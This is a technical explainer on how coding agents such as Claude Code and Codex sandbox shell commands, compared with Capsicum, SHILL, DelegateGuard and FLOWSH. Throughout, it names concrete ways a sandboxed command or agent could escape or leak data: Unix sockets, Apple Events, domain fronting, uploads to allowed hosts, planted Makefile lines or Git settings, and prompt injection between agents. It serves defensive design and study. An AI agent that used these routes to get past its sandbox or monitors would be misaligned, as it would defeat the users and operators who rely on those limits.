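When Claude Code or Codex starts a command's shell in a sandbox, every descendant process inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* mentions Git, package managers and test runners among the programs these limits cover.

Codex uses its sandbox by default. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. The table compares the two for a project under version control.

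| | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Codex in its default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Files a command can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Files it can write | The project and a temporary directory | The project and temporary directories |
| Network access | Only hosts that someone has allowed (none at first) | None |
| Parts of the project that stay read-only | Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and configuration, editor settings and some others | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

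Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover its file-editing tools, which follow permission rules instead, or hooks and local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, much as Swift's package manager does on Linux. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

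### Building the sandbox on Linux

On Linux both agents use bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with a restricted view of the system. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes how Codex does it. For `make test`, the main steps are:

1. Bubblewrap creates new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole system normally shares, such as the network or the list of running processes.
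2. It mounts the computer's files as read-only, mounts the project directory on top as writable, and then makes `.git` and `.codex` read-only again.
3. A helper program inside the sandbox sets the `no_new_privs` flag.
4. The helper installs a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs on each system call before carrying it out.
5. The helper starts the shell, which starts `make`.

The limits are in place before the shell starts, so every descendant inherits them through fork and exec. They apply to each process regardless of its position in the process tree, so a background server stays confined after its parent exits.

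A descendant can't undo the sandbox's namespaces and mounts. A forked child starts in its parent's namespaces and stays there after exec. Returning to the computer's original namespaces requires administrator rights over them, which no process in the sandbox has. A process may be able to create further namespaces inside its own and rearrange the mounts there, but the kernel locks mounts that come from a more privileged namespace. The process can therefore hide more files, but it can't make a read-only directory writable.

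The `no_new_privs` flag, which no descendant can remove, makes the kernel ignore the set-user-ID bit. Sudo depends on that bit, so a Makefile that calls `sudo` can't get root's rights inside the sandbox, even if the `sudoers` file allows it. The next step is to install a seccomp filter, which the kernel lets an ordinary process do only if the flag is set. Otherwise, a user could put a filter on a program that runs as root and make its safety checks fail.

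Seccomp filters also pass to children and survive exec. A child can add another filter, and the kernel then runs all of them and applies the strictest result. No system call removes a filter. A filter can read a system call's number and direct arguments, but it can't follow an argument that points to a file name. Seccomp therefore suits rules such as "no new network connections", while the mounts control access to files. Codex's filter also blocks two system calls that read or write another process's memory, which protects the helper programs that carry network traffic out of the sandbox.

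Codex keeps another Linux mechanism, Landlock, as a fallback. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and what it may do in each, and the kernel enforces the list on that process and the children that inherit it. A child can add a second list, after which an operation must satisfy both. Each rule grants access to everything below a directory, so Landlock alone can't keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project. Codex uses bubblewrap for policies with such exceptions.

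Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. A separate network namespace doesn't block a socket that has a path in the file system. A program at the other end of a socket can act for the command from outside the sandbox. On Windows computers running Linux through WSL2, for example, a command can send Windows a request over a Unix socket to start a program. Without the filter, the sandbox can't block that request. The new program isn't a descendant of the command, so it inherits none of the sandbox's limits.

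### macOS and Windows

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Codex writes a profile of rules and runs the command through `sandbox-exec`, which applies the profile before the command starts. The kernel keeps the profile in force for every child process. Claude Code uses Seatbelt too.

The main risk here is again a program that acts from outside the sandbox. The escape that Homebrew fixed went through LaunchServices, which opens applications. Zed is a code editor with its own coding agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation lists LaunchServices among the system services that sandboxed commands can't reach. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages that applications use to control each other. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

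Windows has no equivalent that suited Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes two designs, both of which run commands with a restricted token, a Windows object that records a process's identity and rights. A write succeeds only if the user may write to the file and the file's permissions also name an identity that Codex created for the sandbox.

Codex's first Windows sandbox needed no administrator rights, but it restricted network access only by setting environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address. A program could ignore those variables and open its own connection. The current sandbox therefore runs commands as one of two extra Windows users, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. An administrator must approve creating the users and the rule once, during setup. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands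 that run directly on Windows.

### What the network proxy sees

A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host against the allowed list and makes connections on the command's behalf. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` so that programs can find the proxy. A descendant process that deletes these variables still can't bypass the proxy, because the sandbox blocks every other route. Programs that ignore the variables, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, can't connect even to an allowed host.

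To open an encrypted web connection, a program sends the proxy a host name and port and requests a tunnel. By default, the proxy can read only the name and port, not the page requested or the data sent, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. An allowlist that includes `github.com` would therefore have let the Nx upload through. Anthropic warns about such broad entries.

The program also supplies the host name, so it can give the proxy an allowed name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. This technique, called domain fronting, may work if the same hosting service handles both sites.

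A proxy can inspect more of the traffic if it decrypts and re-encrypts it. Codex's proxy has a limited mode that permits only HTTP methods meant for reading, such as GET. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that encrypted tunnels hide the method unless the proxy decrypts them. Even then, a GET request can carry a stolen password in the web address. Claude Code has an experimental option for decrypting traffic, but it doesn't filter the contents. Organizations that want such filtering must connect their own proxy.

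Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a user turns on network access but leaves the proxy off, commands can connect to any host without restriction.

Both agents also guard against allowed domain names that resolve to the user's own computer. Without this protection, whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a private service on that computer. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort and recommends lower-level controls for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

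### Which commands still need approval

Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed shell commands without asking. Users can also keep the usual prompts and still have the sandbox. Codex's default mode also runs routine commands in the project without asking, and requests approval when a command needs to use the network or write outside the project.

A few sandboxed commands still go through Claude Code's normal approval process:

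- Commands that match a specific ask rule, such as one for `git push`.
- Commands that delete critical directories.
- Commands such as `make CC=clang`, in which a variable can change which program runs.

Deny rules also still apply, so the text of the entry command still matters. It matters much less than before, because a mistake in judging it no longer gives descendant processes all of the user's authority.

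The sandbox does little to protect the project itself. In the example from the Caper study, `make clean` deleted the source code and its history. With either sandbox, the command could still delete `src/` without a prompt. Codex's sandbox would preserve the history because it makes `.git` read-only, but this also blocks an ordinary `git commit`. Claude Code protects only some of Git's files and allows commits.

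Codex can send requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a reviewer model instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who decides but doesn't widen the sandbox. Claude Code's Auto Mode lets the agent attach a list of hosts to a command. The classifier judges the hosts and the command together, and an approval opens those hosts only for that command and only while it runs.

### Approving a retry outside the sandbox

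Suppose the tests in `make test` need to connect to a database running on the developer's computer. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has its own private version of `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself, so the tests can't reach the database. Claude may then propose to rerun the command outside the sandbox.

In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". The tests need one local connection, but approval gives `make`, the compiler and every test the user's full access to files and the network. If one of the project's dependencies contains malicious code, that code gets the same access.

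In Claude Code, an allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so no prompt appears. To avoid prompts for `make CC=clang`, a user might add `Bash(make *)`, as Anthropic's documentation suggests. Any `make` command that fails in the sandbox can then run again outside it without a prompt. These rules can therefore have much the same effect as Codex's allow rules, which run commands outside the sandbox. Users can prevent this with a rule that always requires a prompt for unsandboxed retries, or with a setting that turns those retries off.

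Users can also permanently exclude chosen commands from Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code checks the text of the whole command line to decide whether an exclusion applies. If a user excludes `docker compose *`, the agent can run that command directly with full access, but a `make` target that calls Docker stays in the sandbox, where Docker doesn't work. Descendants of an excluded command also run outside the sandbox, while descendants of a sandboxed command stay inside even if their names match an exclusion. Sudo's intercept option, by contrast, checks each descendant by name.

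Zed's prompts let the user grant something smaller than full access. The table compares them with the usual choices in Claude Code.

| What the command needs | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|
| A particular host | Allow it for the session or save it for later sessions | Allow it for one action, for the current conversation or always |
| Write access to a particular directory | Add the directory to the session or the settings | The same three choices |
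| No sandbox at all | Approve the retry or exclude the command in the settings | The same three choices, but "always" turns the sandbox off for all later terminal commands |

When the agent asks Zed for more access, it has to give a reason, which Zed shows in the prompt. Zed advises users to choose the narrowest grant and to use one-time approval for unfamiliar commands. A narrow grant follows the principle of least privilege more closely than approving or rejecting the whole command. A temporary grant is also safer than a saved one because the project's files may change before the next run.

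But the smallest grant in Zed covers a whole command. If the user allows `registry.npmjs.org` for one `npm install`, every install hook that runs can contact the registry too. No grant makes Git's files writable inside Zed's sandbox, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to make a commit.

### How people respond to prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, many of which people probably read badly. The best-known evidence is the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code and updated to 97% in August 2026.

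A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most proposed commands are probably safe. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to take a single action. This suggests that users do object when there is something to consider, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence about attention. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repeated prompts wear people down. However, they had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects.

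Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show that users read the remaining prompts more carefully or that less harm occurred. Anthropic's employees may also work differently from other users.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruiting them mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. In one question, they asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet.

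- 64% often did so for at least one of the seven types.
- The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.
- Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference could easily be chance.
- Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

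The last result seems counterintuitive. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, and the link remained. The link doesn't show that knowing about risks makes anyone careless.

The survey's main contribution is to distinguish reviewing an agent's code from reviewing its commands, since a developer can read every line of the code and still approve commands with little scrutiny. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. The 64% figure also includes anyone with even one weak spot out of seven. Approving a command quickly isn't necessarily a mistake if a tight sandbox confines it.

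Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, which supports showing approvers the effects of a command. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A sandbox mainly makes an agent bounded.

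Prompts can also lead users to turn protection off entirely. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For those users, a sandbox that rarely interrupts would be a large improvement, even with its gaps.

### One set of limits for every descendant

The `make test` example shows how coarse these limits are. With either sandbox, the compiler and the test program can't change files elsewhere on the computer, which improves on the default. But the compiler can still rewrite the tests, and the test program can still rewrite the source code. If the sandbox lets the tests reach an internet host, the compiler can reach it too.

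The kernel would let `make` limit each program separately by adding a Landlock list or a seccomp filter before starting it, just as the harness does before it starts the shell. Ordinary build tools don't do this, and the harness can't easily do it for them, because it has no advance information about which programs will run or what each one needs.

The limits are also fixed before the command has read anything. A test that reads only public sample data has the same network access as one that reads a customer database, and access that suits the first may be too broad for the second. Systems such as FLOWSH address this problem by tracking data. The package manager sandboxes in Homebrew and opam avoid some of it by giving downloads and builds different limits, but a coding agent's commands rarely separate into those two steps.

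Tight limits also make a sandbox harder to use. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new need for access requires more configuration. Users have another reason to leave the sandbox whenever a tool fails inside it.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

By default, both sandboxes let commands read most files on the computer, including many passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so a test program can read an SSH key unless the user has denied access to it. Descendant processes inherit tokens in environment variables as usual. The network limits are then the main defense, and they fail if the program can send the data to an allowed host.

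Users can deny access to chosen files and remove chosen variables, but a tool that needs the credential will then stop working. Claude Code also offers a compromise called masking:

1. The sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of the real token.
2. The command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. If the request is going to a host the user has chosen for that token, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value.

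A malicious program can't copy a masked token and use it later from another computer, but it can still use the token while running in the sandbox. If the user has masked a GitHub token for GitHub's servers, the program can send GitHub any request that the token permits, and the proxy will authenticate it. That might be enough to publish the user's private files, as the Nx script did. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can mask tokens in environment variables but blocks credential files completely.

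According to Anthropic, the cloud version of Claude Code also keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox, in a service that handles the agent's Git requests. The service can check that a push goes to the right branch before it adds the credential. This limits what the agent can do with GitHub as well as what it can steal. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasoning: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

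Codex's cloud version provides secrets only during setup, when it installs dependencies, and removes them before the agent starts, which protects them from the agent's commands. An install hook could still read them and send them out, because setup can use the network.

### Files that leave the sandbox

Coding agents change files, and those files remain after the command ends. If a program outside the sandbox later runs one of them, the code runs with that program's permissions. For example, a sandboxed test program could add a line to the Makefile. When the developer later types `make` in an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the developer's full permissions.

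Both sandboxes make certain files read-only to block the most obvious escapes. Git hooks run automatically, and an agent's settings can name programs for it to start, so a command that was able to change either could easily escape the sandbox. The sandbox also has to protect files that don't exist yet, since a command might create them. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing settings file while a command runs.

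A list of protected files can't cover everything that other programs might run. Zed gives two examples that get around its own protection:

- An agent can add a macro to a project written in Rust. The editor's language server, which analyzes the code as the developer works, then runs the macro outside the sandbox.
- An agent can't change the project's `.git` directory, but it can create a second Git repository inside the project with settings that name a program to run. Some developers' terminals call Git every time they display a prompt, which may be enough to start that program.

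Security researchers reported weaknesses of this kind in coding agents' sandboxes in July 2026.

The agent can also cause the problem by itself. `docker compose` reads its instructions from a file in the project. If the user has excluded that command from Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can write the file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside, using the same command line the user excluded.

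For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive. Startup files are easy to protect because projects seldom need to change them, but scripts and build steps are harder because users often ask the agent to edit them.

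## SHILL and Capsicum: giving a child process only what it is handed

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex start with access to the user's whole computer and then restrict it. In a capability system, a process instead starts with no access to files or the network and can use only what another process hands to it.

Two research systems brought this idea to FreeBSD, a Unix system similar to Linux. Capsicum, from 2010, changes the kernel so that a program can give up its ambient authority. SHILL, from 2014, is a scripting language that confines the programs a script starts, without requiring changes to them.

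### Capsicum: open files as capabilities

Unix file descriptors are already close to capabilities. A program can't forge one, and it can pass one to a child or send it to another process through a socket. But Watson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Capsicum* that descriptors carry very broad rights. For example, a process with a descriptor opened only for reading can still change the file's permissions.

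Capsicum adds two main system calls:

- `cap_new` wraps a descriptor in a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A process can wrap the result again, but the kernel accepts only rights that the earlier list included.
- `cap_enter` puts a process into capability mode. The kernel then refuses requests that name something from a system-wide list, such as a file path, a process number or a network address. With a descriptor for `/lib`, the process can open `libc.so.7` in that directory, but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`.

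Capability mode is a flag in a process's credentials. Every descendant inherits the flag and no system call clears it, so a child can't leave the mode. It also can't gain privileges by running a set-user-ID program.

A child process can still receive more rights after it starts. Capsicum's library sets up a socket through which the program that created a sandboxed process can send it more descriptors. A harness built this way could give a running build access to another file after the user approved it, whereas Claude Code may have to rerun the whole command outside its sandbox.

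The changes to existing programs were often small. `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, needed two extra lines to enter capability mode once it had opened its source of data. It could then no longer look up host names, because the lookup code didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending lookups to a background service. The compression program `gzip` needed 409 more lines, 16% of its size, and each run became about 2.4 milliseconds slower. Chromium needed only about 100 lines, because its developers had already divided the browser into separate processes.

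An unmodified `make` would fail at once in capability mode, because starting a program normally requires a file path. Even a program opened by descriptor contains the path of its run-time linker, which loads shared libraries. Capsicum's library works around this, but only if the program that starts the sandbox uses it. A build may start dozens of different tools, and nobody is likely to adapt them all.

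### A SHILL contract for running tests

With SHILL, the extra work is in writing the script. In *SHILL*, Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues (2014) describe a language in which scripts receive files and directories as arguments and can't open anything by its path. A script can go from a directory to the files inside it, but not to its parent, and it can't store a capability for later use. A short separate script runs with the user's normal rights, but it can do almost nothing except open the files and pass them in.

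Each function that a script offers to others has a contract, which lists its arguments and what it may do with them. Suppose that the compiler has already built the test program from the `make test` example. A contract for running it could look like this, in slightly simplified notation:

```
provide run_tests :
  {program : file(+exec, +read, +stat, +path),
   source  : is_dir && readonly,
   output  : dir(+lookup, +create-file with full_priv),
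   wallet  : native_wallet} → void;
```

The function may run `program` and read anything under `source`. It may create files in `output` and has full access to them, but it can't read or change files that were already there. The `wallet` holds the shared libraries that the program needs. The contract doesn't allow the function to create a socket, so the tests can't reach the network or an ssh-agent, even if the agent's address is in their environment.

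SHILL enforces the contract by wrapping each argument in a proxy that permits only the listed operations. If the script tries anything else, SHILL stops it and reports which part broke the contract. An approver can therefore read the contract's few lines instead of the whole script. If the contract omits network access, any network request fails, whereas a short prediction of the script's effects would not stop a request it missed.

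### Starting an ordinary program

Most scripts also need to run programs that know nothing about SHILL. For these, SHILL's `exec` function does the following:

1. It forks a new process and creates a session, a group of processes that share one set of capabilities.
2. It gives the session the capabilities listed in the call and no others.
3. It locks the session and starts the program.

A kernel module then checks the program's file and network operations against the session's capabilities. The usual Unix permissions apply as well. If the module refuses an operation, the program gets an error and continues. Any process the program starts joins the same session by default, so the limits cover the whole process tree. A process can also put a child in a new session with fewer capabilities.

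Even `cat`, which just prints files, needs eight capabilities besides the program itself, its input and its output. SHILL's wallets reduce the work of listing them. A library function finds the program, uses the system tool `ldd` to identify the shared libraries it needs, and collects capabilities for them from directories that the user has granted.

### Four case studies

Moore and colleagues tested SHILL on four tasks, running each version 50 times. A slowdown of 1.2× means the task took 1.2 times as long as without SHILL.

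| Task | What the script was allowed to do | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Grade students' programs, with an existing Bash script in one sandbox | Read submissions and tests, write to a working directory and an output directory, and use the compiler | At most 1.21× |
| The same, rewritten in SHILL | The same, but with no access to other students' work while grading a submission | 1.13× |
| Download, build, install and remove the editor Emacs | Use the network only to download, write to the installation directory only to install, and remove only listed files | Not significant |
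| Run the Apache web server | Read its settings and web pages, use sockets and write logs | At most 1.21× |
| Search the system's source code with `find` and `grep` in one sandbox | Read the source code and the files that both tools need | At most 1.21× |
| The same search, with a separate sandbox for each `grep` | Let each `grep` read only the file that the script selected | 6.01× |

The last version was slow because it created more than 15,000 sandboxes. Sandboxing also slowed short tasks. Removing Emacs took 6.61 times as long as usual, but that was still only 0.82 seconds, mostly spent starting Racket, the language SHILL is written in. Neither problem is likely to slow a coding agent's typical build noticeably, unless the build starts thousands of tiny programs in separate sandboxes.

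Finer control takes more work from the programmer, as the two grading scripts show. Moore and colleagues sandboxed the Bash script without changing it by writing two SHILL scripts of 22 lines each, but one student's program could still read another's submission. To prevent that, they translated the Bash script into a 78-line SHILL script that ran each program in its own sandbox.

The same choice applies to a project's Makefile. If SHILL starts `make` in a sandbox, the compiler and the test program join `make`'s session and get the same rights. To give only the compiler write access to the build directory, someone has to replace that part of the Makefile with SHILL functions that have their own contracts.

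### What breaks when the tests run

The `run_tests` contract looks sensible, but many real test programs would fail under it at first. The table lists likely problems and possible repairs.

| What the tests try to use | What goes wrong | A narrow repair |
|---|---|---|
| A shared library missing from the wallet | The program doesn't start, or fails when it loads a plug-in | Read access to that library's directory |
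| `/tmp` | The program can't create temporary files | Permission to create files there and use only those files |
| A cache in the home directory | The tests run slowly or stop | A new, empty cache directory |
| Settings in the home directory | The tests use the wrong settings or stop | Read access to one settings file |
| Expected results stored beside the source code | The tests can't update them | A copy in the output directory |
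| A local database | The tests can't connect | Permission to use sockets |

Moore and colleagues ran into the first two problems themselves. The OCaml compiler needed a library directory that wasn't in the wallet, and another OCaml tool couldn't write to `/tmp`. They added both directories, with a contract for `/tmp` that let processes read, change or delete only what they had created.

The repairs can undo much of the protection. Granting the whole home directory would be easier than finding one settings file, but it would also expose the user's SSH keys. Even a single settings file may hold an access token. A shared cache is risky too, because a malicious test could put a file there for a later, unconfined build to use.

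SHILL runs on FreeBSD, according to Shill's *Scripting with Least Privilege*, so agents on Linux or macOS would need an equivalent. Landlock could supply some of the file limits on Linux.

### Why rights only shrink down a chain

Both systems follow the same rule when one process starts another. If Cap(*p*) is the set of rights that process *p* holds, then:

```
Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent)
```

This is attenuation written as a formula. It also limits more distant descendants. Suppose P₀ starts P₁, P₁ starts P₂, and so on. Then Cap(Pₙ) ⊆ Cap(P₀) for every *n*, by induction:

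- For *n* = 0, the claim is that Cap(P₀) is a subset of itself, which is true of any set.
- Suppose the claim holds for Pₖ, so Cap(Pₖ) ⊆ Cap(P₀). The rule gives Cap(Pₖ₊₁) ⊆ Cap(Pₖ). Every right of Pₖ₊₁ is therefore a right of Pₖ, and so also of P₀.

The proof assumes that a process gets all its rights from its parent when it starts. If processes in the tree later send each other descriptors, the limit still holds, because none of them has a right that P₀ lacked. A program outside the tree can break the limit by sending in a descriptor that carries a right P₀ lacked, which Capsicum allows. Newly created files also need separate treatment, since no process had rights to them before.

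The formula counts only the rights that a process holds, not what other programs, such as an ssh-agent, would do for it.

Attenuation is also much weaker than least privilege. A child that receives all its parent's rights satisfies the formula, because every set is a subset of itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found in experiments with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, inherit their parent's permissions. The formula can't be used to work out which of those permissions a sub-agent needs.

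### DelegateGuard and permitted leaks

Several systems from 2026 apply attenuation to agents that pass work to other agents. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which a child's grant may match its parent's or be narrower, but never wider. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) also examines what such a rule can't prevent.

In DelegateGuard, a grant specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which labels the data may have, which operations are allowed and where the data may go. It also limits how many more times the holder can delegate. A child's grant can't add anything to its parent's, and its delegation limit must be lower. If the user cancels a task, DelegateGuard revokes every grant derived from that task, so a worker that resumes late can't continue.

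Suppose an agent summarizes a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. The contract contains hidden instructions for the second agent to send the secret clauses to an outside web address. The second agent may obey, but its grant allows it to send data only to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks the message.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with two small language models and 45 attacks. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of them. This mainly shows that the program follows its rules, because each attack required something outside the grant. In a longer test with several rounds of messages, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine. All nine were in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

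Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. Their Proposition 1 concerns a monitor that ignores the content and size of a message, and a destination that is both permitted and visible to an attacker. The proof has three steps:

1. The monitor allows some harmless message to that destination, because a valid grant covers it.
2. Replace the harmless text with a secret, and keep the sender, purpose, operation, declared labels and destination the same.
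3. The monitor receives the same information as before, so it allows the secret too, and the attacker reads it.

The reasoning resembles Zhang and colleagues' lemma about the two builds, in which identical records had to produce the same decision. For shell commands, this means that if a build may upload files to a public GitHub repository, a monitor that doesn't inspect their contents can't tell a test report from the passwords that the Nx script uploaded.

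Reading the content avoids the limit but can block legitimate messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues also tested a monitor that blocked any message containing a marked secret. It stopped every leak in their full workflows, but only 20% of the harmless tasks finished because many legitimate messages contained confidential data. A better monitor might judge whether the recipient should have the data, which is harder than detecting the data.

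The tests support the delegation rules less than the drop in leaks suggests. In full workflows with scripted agents, a plain list of allowed destinations had the same 20% leak rate as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better in ten other attacks that reused canceled permissions or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. Those are real risks, but ten cases written by the system's designers can't show how often they occur.

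### Who writes the grants

DelegateGuard enforces whatever initial grant it receives, so someone has to write a grant that is neither too wide nor too narrow. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

In Capsicum, the programmer chooses what a child process can access. In SHILL, the script's author writes the contract and the user decides which files to pass in. The evidence that people can do this comes mostly from experts. Moore and colleagues wrote SHILL's case studies themselves, and they still had to correct a contract that omitted a necessary right.

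The AGENTCAP system issues short-lived permissions for individual tool calls. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) wrote its policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and compared it with Progent, in which a language model writes the policy for each task. Both systems used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. They let through about the same share of attacks, but agents completed 78% of the attack-free tasks with AGENTCAP and 68% with Progent. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model hadn't anticipated their arguments.

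The handwritten policies had mistakes too. Some attacks succeeded because a policy left an argument or a data field unprotected. An automatic check also found a customer-service policy whose rules contradicted each other, so no agent could use the delete function. The two systems also differ in more than who wrote the policies, so the gap in completed tasks can't be attributed to human skill alone.

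Models also misjudge permissions when they have to choose them in advance. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, on the AuthBench benchmark, frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need.

Agents seem able to work within capabilities that someone else has chosen. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, had agents write their actions in a restricted form of Scala, whose compiler rejects code that uses a capability the code wasn't given. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% this way and 43.3% with ordinary tools. In 131 trials for each of two models, many with hidden attacks, no protected secret appeared in the agent's output.

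The compiler can't check a program that the Scala code starts, such as a shell or a build tool. Odersky and colleagues instead use a list of allowed commands for these programs and recommend adding a sandbox. SHILL's sandboxes were designed to solve this problem by applying a script's limits to ordinary programs too.

Testing a grant may be easier than writing a good one from the start. SHILL has a debugging mode that gives a program every right it requests and logs them all, and the log can serve as a first draft of the grant. The draft is only as trustworthy as that run, because if a malicious test reads an SSH key, the draft will include access to the key.

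*Aletheia* (2026) checks whether the instruction files that projects provide for coding agents request unnecessary permissions. It removes one requested permission at a time and runs the task again. If the results still pass their tests, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia marks the file as suspicious. In its evaluation, it caught all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless rules. Checking a rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

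This method would probably remove access to the SSH key from a draft for `make test`, because the tests would pass without it. It might also remove access to a log file that the tests write only when they fail.

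## FLOWSH: tracking what a command and its children have read

Sandboxes and written grants fix a command's network access before it has read anything, so they can't allow a harmless download from a public website while blocking a request to the same site that includes text from a confidential file in the URL.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for coding agents that tracks what a command and its descendant processes have read. The shell uses this to judge each file they change and each server they contact, and asks for approval only when the combination of what they have read and what they are doing looks dangerous.

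The general technique is information-flow control, which combines taint tracking with rules about where data may go. Earlier versions for agents tracked labels only in the harness, and *ActPlane* (2026) points out that the harness can't observe what a subprocess does.

### Labels and how they combine

FLOWSH gives every file, server and running command a label with two parts:

- Trust. Data is either trusted or untrusted. A web page that strangers can edit is untrusted because it may contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.
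- Permitted readers. Confidential data has a list of people or groups who may read it. Anyone may read public data.

When a command uses data from two sources, FLOWSH combines their labels. The result is trusted only if both sources are trusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two.

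Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which comes from the same line of research, gives an example with email. Alex asks an agent to answer some messages, including one from Priya that contains unpublished sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet. The agent has read both, so the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and it can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it.

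The operation that combines labels is called a join, written ⊔. A join can make a label stricter but never looser, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

### Two policies

FLOWSH takes its two policies from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an earlier paper on agents:

- Act only on trusted input. An action may go ahead if everything that could have influenced it is trusted.
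- Send data only to permitted readers. Data may leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

A network request has to satisfy only one of these policies. Users sometimes want to send a confidential report to an outsider, and if the agent has read nothing untrusted, no stranger can have prompted the request. File changes have to satisfy only the first policy, which FLOWSH relaxes for ordinary project files. The table shows the resulting decisions with the settings that Kim and colleagues used in their tests.

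| What the agent and the command have read | Change ordinary project files | Change Git hooks or files outside the project | Contact an outside server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted data, all public | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Only trusted data, some confidential | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Some untrusted data, all public | Allow | Ask | Allow |
| Some untrusted and some confidential data | Allow | Ask | Ask |

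The second row allows honest mistakes. A model that misunderstands the user can send a confidential file to the wrong place, and FLOWSH won't stop it. Kim and colleagues suggest a stricter setting that removes this exception but requires more approvals.

The first column of decisions is also permissive. FLOWSH allows `make clean` even if it deletes the project's source code, because the policies cover where data goes, not whether the user wanted the change. Caper's approver is better placed to catch that kind of damage.

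### What happens during a command

For each command, FLOWSH does the following:

1. It creates one label for the command, which starts as the label of everything the model has read so far in the conversation.
2. It starts the shell in a bubblewrap sandbox and its own cgroup. It clears inherited environment variables and hides other programs' Unix sockets, so descendants get no tokens from the environment and can't use an ssh-agent.
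3. A monitor in the kernel records every file that any process in the cgroup opens for reading or runs. FLOWSH joins the labels of those files into the command's label.
4. All network traffic passes through a proxy. Before forwarding a request, FLOWSH pauses the processes, catches up on the monitor's records and checks the label against the destination. If it allows the request, it adds the server's own label before any reply arrives.
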